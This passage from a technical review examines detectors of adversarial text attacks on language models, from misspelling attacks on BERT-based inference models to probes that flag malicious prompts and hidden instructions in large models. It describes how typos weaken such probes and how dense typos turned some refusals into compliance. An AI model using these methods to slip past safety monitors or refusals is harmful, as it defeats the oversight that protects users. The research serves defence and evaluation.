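| Typo chosen by an attacker, answer changes | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| Accidental typo, answer changes | No | Slightly | Yes |
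| Accidental typo, answer stays the same | No | Slightly | No |
| Fundraising letter, answered correctly | No | Yes | No |
| Familiar kind of text, answered wrongly | No | No | Yes |

A premise-hypothesis pair with an accidental typo counts as benign, so an adversarial-example detector that flags it produces a false positive. If the detector were instead meant to catch likely errors, the flag would be correct when the typo changed the model's answer.

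When an attacker and an honest writer produce the same text, no score computed from the text alone can show which of them wrote it. Suppose that 1% of inputs are successful attacks by misspelling, that 20% of the others contain an accidental typo, and that 5% of those typos cause a wrong answer. Accidental typos then cause wrong answers on 0.99 × 0.20 × 0.05, or about 1%, of all inputs. Even someone who could identify every misspelling and every wrong answer would be right only about half the time when calling a misspelled input with a wrong answer an attack.

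### The same edits, with and without a search

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, designed the character-level attack that Liu and colleagues later adopted. Its four edits (swaps, drops, additions and neighbouring-key substitutions) are ordinary typing mistakes. Pruthi and colleagues left the first and last letters of each word unchanged because people can usually read a word whose inner letters are jumbled. They also skipped very common words and words of fewer than four letters. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) likewise describes the TextBugger attack as a way to generate misspellings.

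Unlike careless errors, the attack's edits come from a search. The program tries the allowed edits one at a time until one changes the model's answer. If none does, it keeps the edit that most reduced the model's confidence and tries adding a second. A single edit per review lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two edits lowered it to 24.6%. In a check of 50 successfully attacked reviews, 48 still conveyed the original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

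A search succeeds so often because it has many edits to choose from. The word "declined" has seven places for an extra letter, and so 182 possible insertions. If each of 200 edits independently had a 1% chance of changing the answer, a random typo would do so 1% of the time, but a search through all 200 would succeed 87% of the time. In line with this, Pruthi and colleagues found that adding letters, which offers the most possible edits, reduced BERT's accuracy more than swapping them. Even after fine-tuning on reviews with random typos, BERT's accuracy under the one-edit attack was only 41.0%.

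Liu and colleagues applied these edits to randomly selected words and allowed far more of them, so their version looks more like heavy accidental noise that stops when the answer changes. One of their examples contains "a sotry of two misifts who don't stad a ccange alUone". A spelling checker would flag this text without any information about the victim model.

Correcting misspellings removes the need to decide whether they were deliberate. Pruthi and colleagues put a small word-recognition model before the classifier to replace each misspelled word with its best guess at the intended word. When the model has no guess, one version inserts a neutral word such as "a". That version raised BERT's accuracy under the one-edit attack from 45.8% to 75.0%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews by 2 points. The same correction can help people who misspell words by accident, but substituting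 a neutral word is riskier in inference than in classifying reviews.

### Spelling errors in the NLI stress tests

Before BERT existed, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) measured how much random misspelling harms NLI models (*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*). They altered the MultiNLI development pairs by swapping two neighbouring letters in a randomly chosen word of the hypothesis or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They made these changes without checking how a model responded, so the altered text is noise rather than an attack.

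| Model | How it combines the words | Matched: original → misspelled | Mismatched: original → misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | Stacked recurrent networks | 74.2% → 51.1% | 74.8% → 49.8% |
| InferSent | Recurrent network, largest values | 70.3% → 58.3% | 70.6% → 59.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Recurrent networks with attention, also reads letters | 73.7% → 68.3% | 72.8% → 69.1% |
| BiLSTM baseline | Recurrent network, average | 70.2% → 65.0% | 70.8% → 65.1% |
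| RiverCorners | Recurrent network, average and attention | 71.3% → 66.6% | 71.6% → 67.0% |
| Bag of words | Sum of word vectors | 63.5% → 60.3% | 64.2% → 60.6% |

The average loss was about 9 points on both sets, so misspellings did no more harm in unfamiliar genres than in familiar ones. Individual models lost between 3 and 25 points. Naik and colleagues say the two largest losses occurred because those models rely on vectors for whole words, which are missing for most misspelled forms. But the bag-of-words model also relies on such vectors, and it had the smallest loss. Their other explanation, which fits that model better, is that one bad vector has little effect when a model adds or averages the vectors of all the words.

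The figures in the table match those in the paper's appendix for misspelled nouns and adjectives only. The Nie and Bansal model lost even more accuracy when the program swapped letters in any word of the hypothesis, scoring 43.0% on the matched set. Natural misspellings cause far fewer problems. Naik and colleagues sampled 100 of this model's errors on the original matched pairs and traced only 3 to bad spelling or grammar.

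### What a misspelling does to confidence and perplexity

Misspelled text can make a victim model err more often without giving a detector an unusual score. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues used the matched part of the misspelled collection to test whether RoBERTa's confidence and GPT-2's perplexity could separate misspelled pairs from ordinary MultiNLI pairs. The AUROC was 0.577 for low confidence and 0.439 for high perplexity, both fairly close to chance. Catching 95% of the misspelled pairs by low confidence would also mean flagging 92.4% of the ordinary ones.

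These results are poor for finding misspelled text but fairly good for an adversarial-example detector, because a score that barely responds to harmless typos will cause few extra false alarms. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal spread, a confidence threshold that flags 10% of ordinary pairs would flag about 16% of misspelled ones, and a perplexity threshold set the same way would flag about 7%. A stricter confidence threshold that flags 1% of ordinary pairs would flag about 2% of misspelled ones, which is a small absolute increase but doubles the false alarms for people who make spelling mistakes.

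The perplexity result is odd because a misspelling should make a text less probable under a language model, not more. Arora and colleagues classify spelling errors as a background shift, which perplexity usually detects better than confidence does, but they do not explain the exception. The two collections may differ in more than spelling. Their simple classifier, trained on word counts from both, separated them with an AUROC of 0.984, which is surprisingly high if most misspelled forms are too rare to learn. A difference in formatting or in the choice of pairs could also have affected the perplexity figure.

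The test also used only light noise, with one misspelled word per pair, and did not use distances to a reference set. It provides little evidence of how LID or MDRE would treat a benign pair with five typos.

### Random noise as a control

Image researchers recognised early that a detector might respond to any alteration, not just an attack. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, therefore tested their detector on unaltered, adversarial and randomly noisy images, counting the noisy ones as benign. They added random noise of the same average size as the attack's changes for attacks that shift many pixels slightly, and pushed an equal number of randomly chosen pixels to an extreme for attacks that do this to a few pixels.

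Their detector combines the density of training images of the predicted class around the input's vector with the same kind of model uncertainty that ADDMU uses. Across all the attacks, its AUROC was 0.926 on handwritten digits, 0.855 on small photographs and 0.902 on house numbers.

The control helps because of how the AUROC is built. With equal numbers of clean and noisy benign images,

AUROC = ½ (AUROC against clean images + AUROC against noisy images)

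A detector that measured only the size of an alteration could perfectly separate adversarial images from clean ones, but would do no better than chance at separating them from noisy ones. Its overall AUROC therefore could not exceed ½ (1 + 0.5) = 0.75. A higher AUROC shows that the detector responds to something specific to attacks, at least compared with that kind of noise.

Ma and colleagues used the same three groups in equal numbers, and LID's AUROC was above 0.82 for every attack and image collection. The AUROC of 0.989 given earlier for the strongest attack on small photographs implies an AUROC of at least 0.978 against noisy images alone. In a plot of 100 images of each kind, the clean and noisy images had such similar LID values that their lines overlapped.

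Feinman and colleagues report one AUROC below the limit, 0.722 for a one-step attack on small photographs. A detector that cannot tell attacks from noise could produce this score, but a paired comparison makes that unlikely. The attacked image had a lower density than its original in 70.1% of cases and a lower density than its noisy counterpart in 69.6%, so random noise hardly affected the density. Uncertainty was more sensitive to noise. On digits, 92.2% of images attacked in this way had higher uncertainty than their originals, but only 79.5% had higher uncertainty than their noisy counterparts.

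Feinman and colleagues trained their detector only on original and adversarial images and added noisy ones in testing, so the detector could not learn that noise was harmless. Ma and colleagues included noisy images in both the training and test sets. Their result shows that LID can be trained to ignore noise, but not that it would ignore a kind of noise missing from the training set. Neither test included blur, a different camera or other ordinary changes.

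Noise can also cause the victim model to make mistakes. The accuracy of Feinman and colleagues' classifier on images of house numbers fell from 92.2% for ordinary images to 79.2% for noisy ones. A noisy image that the classifier gets wrong is comparable to the accidental typo "decilned".

Liu and colleagues otherwise followed the image experiments but left out the noisy group, so they inferred, rather than measured, that noisy examples would affect LID and MDRE. It is also unclear what their detectors learned from the character-level attacks. LID was correct on 73.3% of texts in the MultiNLI test. If its errors were evenly divided between attacked and original pairs, it flagged 73% of the attacked pairs and 27% of the originals. For harmless pairs with as many typos as the attacked ones, the false positive rate could be close to 27% if LID responds to whatever misleads the victim model, or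 close to 73% if it responds to misspelling.

A text version of the control would be easy to make. For each attacked pair, a program would apply the same number and kinds of edits to the original as the attack did, but without querying the victim model. The model would misclassify some of these copies by chance, but they would still belong in the benign class because dropping them would remove the hardest cases.

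### Typos and probes on language models

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how typos affect the internal vectors of current language models. It studies probes that use these vectors to detect malicious messages, such as requests for a phishing email or hidden instructions meant to take over the model. A typo doesn't change the purpose of such a message, so it shouldn't change the probe's classification.

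They first measured the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words. When they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, the vector at the mistyped token rotated by 43° to 56° on average, but its length hardly changed. In Llama, the disturbance fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens at all four layers tested, and the decline was similar in the other two models.

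The position of a typo strongly affects a probe that reads only the last token of the message. In Llama, a neighbouring-key typo ten tokens before the end rotated the final vector by 4.7°. Replacing a final question mark with a full stop rotated it by 7.9°, and replacing it with a slash rotated it by 26.4°. The average angle between the final vectors of different prompts was 34.6°. Two typos close together had about 1.6 times the effect of one.

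David and colleagues then trained a linear probe on Llama's last layer with 168,440 messages from 29 datasets. They tested it by making up to five small changes near the end of each message, which altered 3.3 characters on average: two neighbouring-key typos, a misplaced capital, and changes to the final question mark or full stop. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many malicious messages. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925.

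These TPR figures use a threshold reset for the misspelled messages, so a misplaced threshold cannot explain the loss. The typos made the ranking worse in the region that matters at a low FPR. Benign scores tended to rise and malicious scores tended to fall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by at least 0.185 for about 5% of benign messages and fell by at least 0.49 for about 5% of malicious ones. Because of the reset, the figures do not show how many benign misspelled messages the original threshold would have flagged.

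A more complex classifier reading the same token lost just as much, but reading more tokens reduced the loss. The table shows the change in true positive rate, in percentage points, at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column shows a stress test in which David and colleagues put a typo in every second word.

| What the probe reads | Typos near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
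| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, equal weights | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, highest scores only | −0.5 | −3.9 |

About three edits near the end harmed the last-token probe more than typos in half the words did. Equal weighting worked worst when typos were everywhere and best against a few typos, much as averaging seems to have protected the older NLI models.

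The most effective repair is to add about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the message and read the vector at the end of that text, where the disturbance has mostly faded. The system then discards the added text and lets the model answer the original message, so the user sees no difference. With a probe retrained for the new position, the TPR was 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on misspelled ones, a loss of 0.6 points instead of 12. Training the original probe on messages with typos left a loss of 3.7 points. The extra text added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request.

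The benefit is less clear for messages from a new source. When David and colleagues held out one dataset at a time, the last-token probe's TPR on clean messages averaged only 38.9%, and typos lowered it by another 3.5 points. With the added text, TPR on clean messages rose to 47.2%, but typos then lowered it by 4.5 points, so the added text did not reduce the loss from typos. The new source lowered TPR far more than typos did. Some held-out datasets already had such low scores that typos could hardly lower them further.

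Some of this noise is also hard to call ordinary. David and colleagues do not claim that their combination of edits matches what users type, and the heavier noise changed the models' behaviour. An AI judge compared the responses to clean and misspelled prompts and classed them as responses to the same request in 94.6% of cases. With a typo in every second word, however, Llama switched from refusing to complying on about 20% of the malicious prompts, so typos that dense are not harmless, regardless of who makes them.

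### What carries over to inference detectors

An NLI model's vectors can move a long way while its answer stays the same. Rotating a vector of length R by an angle θ moves it by 2R sin(θ/2), so a rotation of 45° moves it by 0.77R and one of 4.7° by only 0.08R. For a detector that uses nearest-neighbour distances, the first change could be large and the second negligible, depending on how far apart benign texts normally lie. Dividing each vector by its length, as Müller and Hein propose for images, would not help, because the typo changes the vector's direction and not its length.

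Inference pairs are also short, averaging 34 words in MultiNLI, so a disturbance has few tokens over which to fade. When David and colleagues misspelled "France" as "Crance" in a six-word question, Llama's final vector rotated by 44.2°, although the model still answered "Paris". If the hypothesis comes last in a language model's input, a typo there will often be within ten tokens of the end.

The effect of a typo may not fade in BERT as it does in Llama. Llama processes text from left to right, so a typo can affect only the vectors at and after its own position. BERT's vectors depend on the words on both sides, and LID uses the vector of the marker at the start of the input, which comes before any typo, so there is no reason to expect the disturbance to have faded there. Extra text after the pair would also change the vectors of every earlier token, including the marker. A system could run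 BERT a second time just for the detector, but nobody appears to have tested whether that would help.

The direction of the errors may differ too. The probes in *Latent Undertow* were trained to recognise malicious requests on clean text, so nothing in their training linked typos to malice, and the reported loss consists of missed attacks. When a detector is fitted on character-level attacks and clean originals, almost all the misspellings are in the adversarial class. The detector is therefore likely to learn that misspelled text is an attack, and its errors on careless writers would be false alarms. Adding harmless misspelled pairs to the benign half of the fitting set, as Ma and colleagues did with noisy images, would remove that shortcut.

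## New attacks, datasets and models

A detector that has learned to treat misspellings as attacks is little use against an attacker who switches to synonyms. Researchers can measure this dependence by fitting a detector under one condition and testing it, unchanged, under another. For natural language inference, the evidence comes from a test that varied the attacks. Tests that varied the dataset or the victim model used reviews and news articles or, in the largest tests, malicious prompts to large language models, which are a different detection target.

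### Attacks missing from the fitting set

In *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) built AdvNet, a detector based on BERT's attention heads. An attention head is a component that controls how much each token's vector draws on the vectors of the other tokens, and BERT has 12 of them in each of its 12 layers. For each input, AdvNet works as follows:

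1. With BERT's own weights frozen, it gives each of the 144 heads a gate between 0 and 1. It adjusts the gates to support BERT's original answer and keeps the heads whose gates rise fastest, usually 20 to 40 of them.
2. It records a value for every gate.
3. In the middle four layers, it switches off the heads it had kept and switches on the others. It then records whether BERT's answer changes and how confident the new answer is.
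4. It reads a provisional answer from each earlier layer of this altered network, and counts how many match the original answer and how often the answer changes from layer to layer.
5. A small neural network turns these 161 numbers into a decision.

AdvNet is based on the idea that a model's answer to an attacked text depends on a fragile combination of attention heads. On MultiNLI, switching the middle heads changed BERT's answer for 24.8% of attacked pairs and 11.0% of benign ones. AdvNet does not compare an input with a reference set, but the network in step 5 must be fitted on a set of attacks.

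AdvNet's accuracy on MultiNLI was 72.6%, its lowest on ten tasks but still higher than that of FGWS and DISP, which scored only about 60%. All three detectors did much better on SNLI, the other large inference dataset, where AdvNet scored 82.5%, FGWS 75.4% and DISP 72.9%, so something other than the inference task must make MultiNLI harder. It could be the wider range of genres, but Biju and colleagues do not specify whether they used the matched or the mismatched set. MultiNLI also had fewer attacked pairs than SNLI (548 compared with 1,262), but a small fitting set can't be the whole reason, since AdvNet reached 86.1% on a question-answering task with only 395 attacked examples.

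The attacks came from 11 programs, seven that change words and four that change letters. One replaces words with antonyms, which in natural language inference will often change the correct label as well as the model's answer, so some of the "adversarial" pairs are probably not adversarial in the usual sense.

To test AdvNet on unfamiliar attacks, Biju and colleagues trained it on a quarter, half or three quarters of the attack types and measured its accuracy on the rest. The last column shows its accuracy when it was trained on all the types.

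| Dataset | 25% of types | 50% of types | 75% of types | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 57.4% | 62.3% | 67.0% | 72.6% |
| SNLI | 57.9% | 67.2% | 73.4% | 82.5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 57.8% | 69.9% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| News topics (AG News) | 63.7% | 71.4% | 83.6% | 91.8% |

Biju and colleagues attribute most of the loss to smaller fitting sets rather than a failure to generalise, because accuracy on the unseen types was close to accuracy on the complete test set. For MultiNLI, accuracy on the complete set was 58.8%, 61.3% and 68.9%.

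This comparison is weak because the complete test set also contains the unseen types. When AdvNet has seen a quarter of the types, the other three quarters make up most of the complete set, so the two figures would be similar even if AdvNet did much better on familiar attacks. If all types are equally common, the MultiNLI figures imply an accuracy of about 63% on the familiar types and 57% on the others. The same calculation gives 60% and 62% when AdvNet has seen half the types, and 70% and 67% when it has seen three quarters. The differences have no clear pattern, and the samples are small. A fifth of 548 attacked pairs is about 110, and a quarter of the types would supply fewer than 30 of them.

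Another of their results counts against their explanation. With only 40% of the fitting examples, AdvNet still beat the best rival detector on most of the ten tasks. With half of the attack types, which should leave more than 40% of the examples, it did so on only two, MultiNLI and a paraphrase task. Losing variety in the attacks therefore seems to do more harm than losing examples.

Accuracy fell on the familiar attack types too, so poor generalisation to new attacks doesn't fully explain the results. Biju and colleagues may have removed attacked texts without removing a matching number of benign ones. The network would then have learned from mostly benign examples and become less likely to flag any text. Varying the number of attack types while keeping the number of attacked examples fixed would distinguish between these explanations.

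### How the victim reacts when a word is hidden

In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) tested their detector on new datasets and victim models as well as new attacks. The detector hides each word in turn and checks how well the victim's answer holds up. If y* is the victim's prediction for the full text x, and f(x∖x_i)_y is its raw score (logit) for class y when word x_i is hidden, then

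WDR(x_i) = f(x∖x_i)_{y*} − max over y ≠ y* of f(x∖x_i)_y

A word has a negative word-level differential reaction (WDR) if hiding it changes the model's prediction. In one film review, an attack changed "the worst trash" to "the tough trash" and "a sick joke" to "a silly joke", which switched the victim model's prediction from negative to positive. Hiding "tough" restored the negative prediction (WDR −3.64). In the original review, hiding "worst" left the prediction negative (WDR 3.43). A set of small decision trees takes the sorted WDR values for all the words and classifies the text.

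Mosca and colleagues fitted one detector on IMDb film reviews and another on AG News. For both, they used word-level PWWS attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They then tested both detectors in other settings without refitting them. The table shows F1 scores. In some rows, the attack is BAE, which uses BERT to choose replacements that suit the context.

| Texts, victim model and attack | Fitted on film reviews | Fitted on news |
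|---|---|---|
| IMDb, DistilBERT, PWWS | 92.1 | 91.4 |
| AG News, DistilBERT, PWWS | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT, BAE | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| AG News, DistilBERT, BAE | 81.0 | 86.4 |
| Yelp, BERT, PWWS | 89.4 | 86.2 |
| Yelp, BERT, TextFooler | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT, PWWS | 74.1 | 75.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT, BAE | 68.5 | 71.0 |

The first two rows are the most informative, because they compare a detector fitted on a different dataset with one fitted on the same dataset. Moving between film reviews and news lowered performance by less than one point in either direction, even though both the task and the number of labels changed. On AG News under BAE, an attack new to both detectors, the detector fitted on film reviews did 5 points worse than the one fitted on news.

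The film-review detector scored 92.4 when the victim model was BERT but about 84 when it was either of two older kinds of network. The news detector scored at least 91 for all three.

Both detectors did badly on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film reviews. Mosca and colleagues suggest that a short benign text may contain only a few words that matter, so hiding one of them can change the classifier's prediction just as hiding an attacker's word does. Their figures support this. The film-review detector still caught 85% of the PWWS attacks on Rotten Tomatoes, so most of its errors must have been false alarms. Its F1 score implies an FPR of roughly 36%, compared with about 10% on IMDb. Mosca and colleagues did not fit a detector on Rotten Tomatoes, so it is unclear how much refitting would help.

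Inference pairs probably cause the same problem. If the premise is "A dog is asleep" and the hypothesis is "A dog is awake", the contradiction depends on "awake", and hiding that word could change the model's answer to neutral even though nobody has altered the pair. Mosca and colleagues did not test inference or character-level attacks.

### How far a vector moves when a word is hidden

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, also hide words, but they measure the change in the text's vector and not the change in the victim's answer. GPS first averages the last-layer vectors of all the tokens to get a single vector e for the text. It ranks the words by how strongly a small change in each word's input vector would affect the victim's loss, and then hides each of the top 20 separately. If e_k is the text's vector with word k hidden, the sensitivity is one minus the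 cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

s_k = 1 − (e · e_k) / (‖e‖ ‖e_k‖)

A small recurrent network takes the sensitivity and importance of each selected word, in the original word order, and classifies the text as adversarial or benign. The average sensitivity was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for benign ones. Choosing words at random gave almost the same ratio, so the attack seems to make the whole text's vector less stable. Even so, the network detected attacks more accurately with gradient-based ranking than with random words in all 18 combinations of dataset, attack and victim model.

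When Tuck and Verma fitted GPS on Yelp reviews, its F1 score was 0.883 on Yelp and 0.878 on IMDB. In the same test, the score of a rival detector fell from 0.913 to 0.755. That detector measures sharpness, meaning how much a small change to the input can increase the victim model's loss. GPS did worst when they fitted it on DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, and tested it on the word-level BERT-Attack. Its score then fell from 0.943 to 0.649.

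These pairs of figures mix the effect of moving the detector with the difficulty of the new test. Comparing each result with that of a detector fitted on the target condition isolates the first effect:

| Fitted on → used on | GPS, moved | GPS, fitted on target | Sharpness, moved | Sharpness, fitted on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → IMDB | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.755 | 0.886 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 0.855 | 0.883 | 0.765 | 0.913 |
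| DeepWordBug → BERT-Attack | 0.649 | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack → DeepWordBug | 0.862 | 0.943 | 0.836 | 0.835 |
| DeepWordBug → TextFooler | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| TextFooler → BERT-Attack | 0.839 | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| RoBERTa → DeBERTa | 0.827 | 0.852 | 0.758 | 0.841 |
| DeBERTa → RoBERTa | 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.774 | 0.835 |

On this comparison, GPS loses 2 to 3 points when moved between review datasets, and the sharpness detector loses 13 to 15. The largest loss for GPS, when it moves from DeepWordBug to BERT-Attack, is about 20 points rather than 29, because BERT-Attack is harder to detect whichever attack GPS is fitted on. The opposite move lowers its score by 8 points, from the 0.943 it reaches when fitted on DeepWordBug to 0.862, although the original figures show a rise from 0.844 to 0.862.

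Tuck and Verma attribute the worst case to DeepWordBug being the weakest of the three attacks, and say that a detector fitted on a weak attack does not transfer well to a stronger one. But the same detector lost only 3 points on TextFooler, which, like BERT-Attack, is a word-level attack. The difference may arise because BERT-Attack uses a language model to choose replacements that suit their context, and these may disturb the vector less than a typo does.

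The sharpness detector showed the opposite pattern: changing the attack did not affect it, but it lost accuracy whenever the dataset or the victim model changed. Because it uses a fixed threshold, a shift in the typical sharpness of benign texts could explain these losses even if sharpness still separated adversarial from benign texts equally well. F1 scores alone cannot confirm this. The two detectors fail under different changes, and a single verdict on how well a detector "generalises" would hide that difference.

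Tuck and Verma did not test GPS on natural language inference. Their datasets cover only sentiment and news topics, and both dataset transfers were from one review dataset to another.

### Probes that learn the dataset

Probes on large language models receive more varied inputs. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, each on one benign and one malicious dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on test prompts from the same two datasets.

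They then used three new datasets to test probes whose benign training data was Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They describe the losses as 15 to 99 points, but the losses were much larger on malicious prompts than on benign ones. Compared with the original test, accuracy was 4 to 21 points lower on Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, and 56 to 99 points lower on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of malicious prompts. One probe on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 correctly accepted 94.6% of the Dolly prompts but caught only 0.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% of AdvBench. Most of the failures were therefore malicious prompts that the probes classified as benign.

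Wang and colleagues ran several experiments to find out what the probes had learned:

- **Word counts.** A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored 84–100% on the original test, and usually more than 95%. The test can therefore be passed without any grasp of harm, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same clues.
- **Harmless substitutes.** GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the resulting prompts, all of which should have counted as benign.
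- **New phrasing.** When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless prompts, the probes correctly accepted 83–100% of them. The original sentence patterns had caused most of the false alarms.
- **Alarming words.** The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process", so individual words mattered as well.

The experiments with harmless substitutes and new phrasing give the strongest evidence, because they change the wording while the prompts remain harmless. The language models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes failed to extract that distinction. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of prompts in every dataset tested.

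A more flexible probe may not solve the problem, although the type of classifier can matter. *False Sense of Security* reports similar failures for different classifiers and for vectors from early, middle and late layers. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), three classifiers that used features from a model's attention heads all had an AUROC of about 0.98 on familiar data. On Japanese prompts, the linear ones scored 0.01 to 0.08 and the tree-based one scored 0.228, so all three ranked the prompts in roughly the reverse order. The difference between them had not shown up on the familiar data.

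### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*False Sense of Security* trained its probes on only two datasets, which makes it easy for them to learn shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used a benchmark of 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. It applied leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which means that for each dataset, it trained a probe on all the others and tested it on the one left out. An ordinary test splits the prompts at random, so the training and test prompts come from the same datasets.

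For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. The drop was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. The ordinary score was above 0.99 for every model, so an ordinary test would have given no reason to prefer one of these probes over another.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so accuracy can be compared with and without training prompts from the same source. The prompts for the two columns are not identical.

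| Dataset | Contents | Same source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Half benign, half attacks | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 60% benign, 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | 70% benign, 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 63% benign, 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% |

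The Enron result is the closest parallel to the fundraising letters mentioned earlier. The Enron emails are all benign, but the probe's false positive rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when Enron was left out of its training data. Leaving out other benign sources led to far fewer false positives. The probe flagged only 0.4% of Dolly prompts when Dolly was left out, probably because the remaining datasets included similar instructions.

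Training on many datasets helps. At its default threshold, Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when the tested dataset was left out of training. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on two datasets, using the same model, caught 15–42% of AdvBench and 7.5–29% of HarmBench. But AdvBench and HarmBench are similar, and Fomin trained on each when testing on the other. When Fomin left out both, average accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. A new dataset may therefore be much easier for a probe if the training data include a similar one.

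Fomin also found that a simple classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from, using the model's vector, with 89.1% accuracy. A probe could easily learn to rely on this information, because 11 of the 17 datasets in the main test are either entirely benign or entirely malicious, so the dataset determines the label. However, the gap did not come only from these datasets, since it was still 12.5 points across five datasets that contain reasonable proportions of both kinds of prompt.

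The gap is plausibly caused by the detector recognising which dataset an example came from, but Fomin does not claim to have proved this. When Fomin removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, the overall AUROC fell by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify the dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify malicious inputs. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

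A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance to the benign and malicious class means was 5.8 points less accurate on new datasets than the ordinary probe.

In *Latent Undertow*, whose typo experiments appear above, David and colleagues repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test with 29 datasets. Their best probe averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on new datasets and 0.998 on familiar ones. So adding 11 datasets did not close the gap, although the two averages cover different datasets and probes.

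### Asking the model to classify the prompt

David and Fomin (2026) describe a partial remedy in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They add a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to begin its answer by calling the input "malicious" or "benign". This instruction replaces the neutral text that David and colleagues used against typos, and the system likewise discards it before the model answers. They tested three models on 13 datasets, again training without the dataset under test. The averages in the table cover the nine datasets that contain malicious prompts.

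| Model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, with instruction | TPR at 1% FPR, no instruction | TPR at 1% FPR, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |

AUROC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The improvement at a low FPR was much larger for Llama and Gemma, but the probes still missed about half or more of the malicious prompts. Results varied widely between datasets. With the instruction, Llama's probe caught 94% of the AdvBench prompts but only 31% of the Deepset prompts. For Qwen, the instruction lowered the TPR on Mosscap from 14.9% to 0.5%.

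David and Fomin varied the instruction to see which part of it helped. Asking the model to classify inputs as "A" or "B", which are meaningless labels, improved AUROC about as much as asking it to classify them as "malicious" or "benign". Adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean made no difference for Llama or Qwen and helped Gemma slightly. The overall ranking therefore seems to depend more on asking for a classification than on the class names. But the names mattered at a strict threshold. For Llama, the real names raised the TPR at a 1% FPR by 20 points, whereas the meaningless ones lowered it by 8.

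The vectors may explain the result for Gemma. For each source of attacks, David and Fomin calculated the direction from the average benign vector to the average malicious one. Without an added instruction, these directions had little in common, with an average cosine of 0.18. With a classification instruction, the cosine was 0.90, so a direction learned from some sources worked much better on another. This doesn't explain the result for Llama, whose directions already transferred well without an instruction but whose AUROC rose the most.

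### Which signals travel

The detectors whose performance dropped least on a new dataset compare a text with altered copies of itself. WDR tests whether hiding a word changes the victim model's answer, and a score of zero marks the point where the answer changes on any dataset. GPS compares the text's vector with its vector after a word is hidden. If a genre moves both vectors in the same way, much of its effect cancels out. A probe that uses the vector's position lacks this protection, because the position also reflects the text's source. The same is true of MDRE and other detectors that measure distance to a fixed reference set.

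Detectors that compare a text with itself still need benign texts to react in the same way everywhere. Short film reviews did not meet this condition for WDR, and inference probably breaks it more often. RSV and ADDMU's hidden-word test both did poorly on inference, but ADDMU did better when it switched off parts of the network. A promising detector for inference might therefore disturb the network rather than the words. AdvNet does this, but its accuracy on MultiNLI was only 72.6%, and its accuracy fell when attacks were missing from the fitting set.

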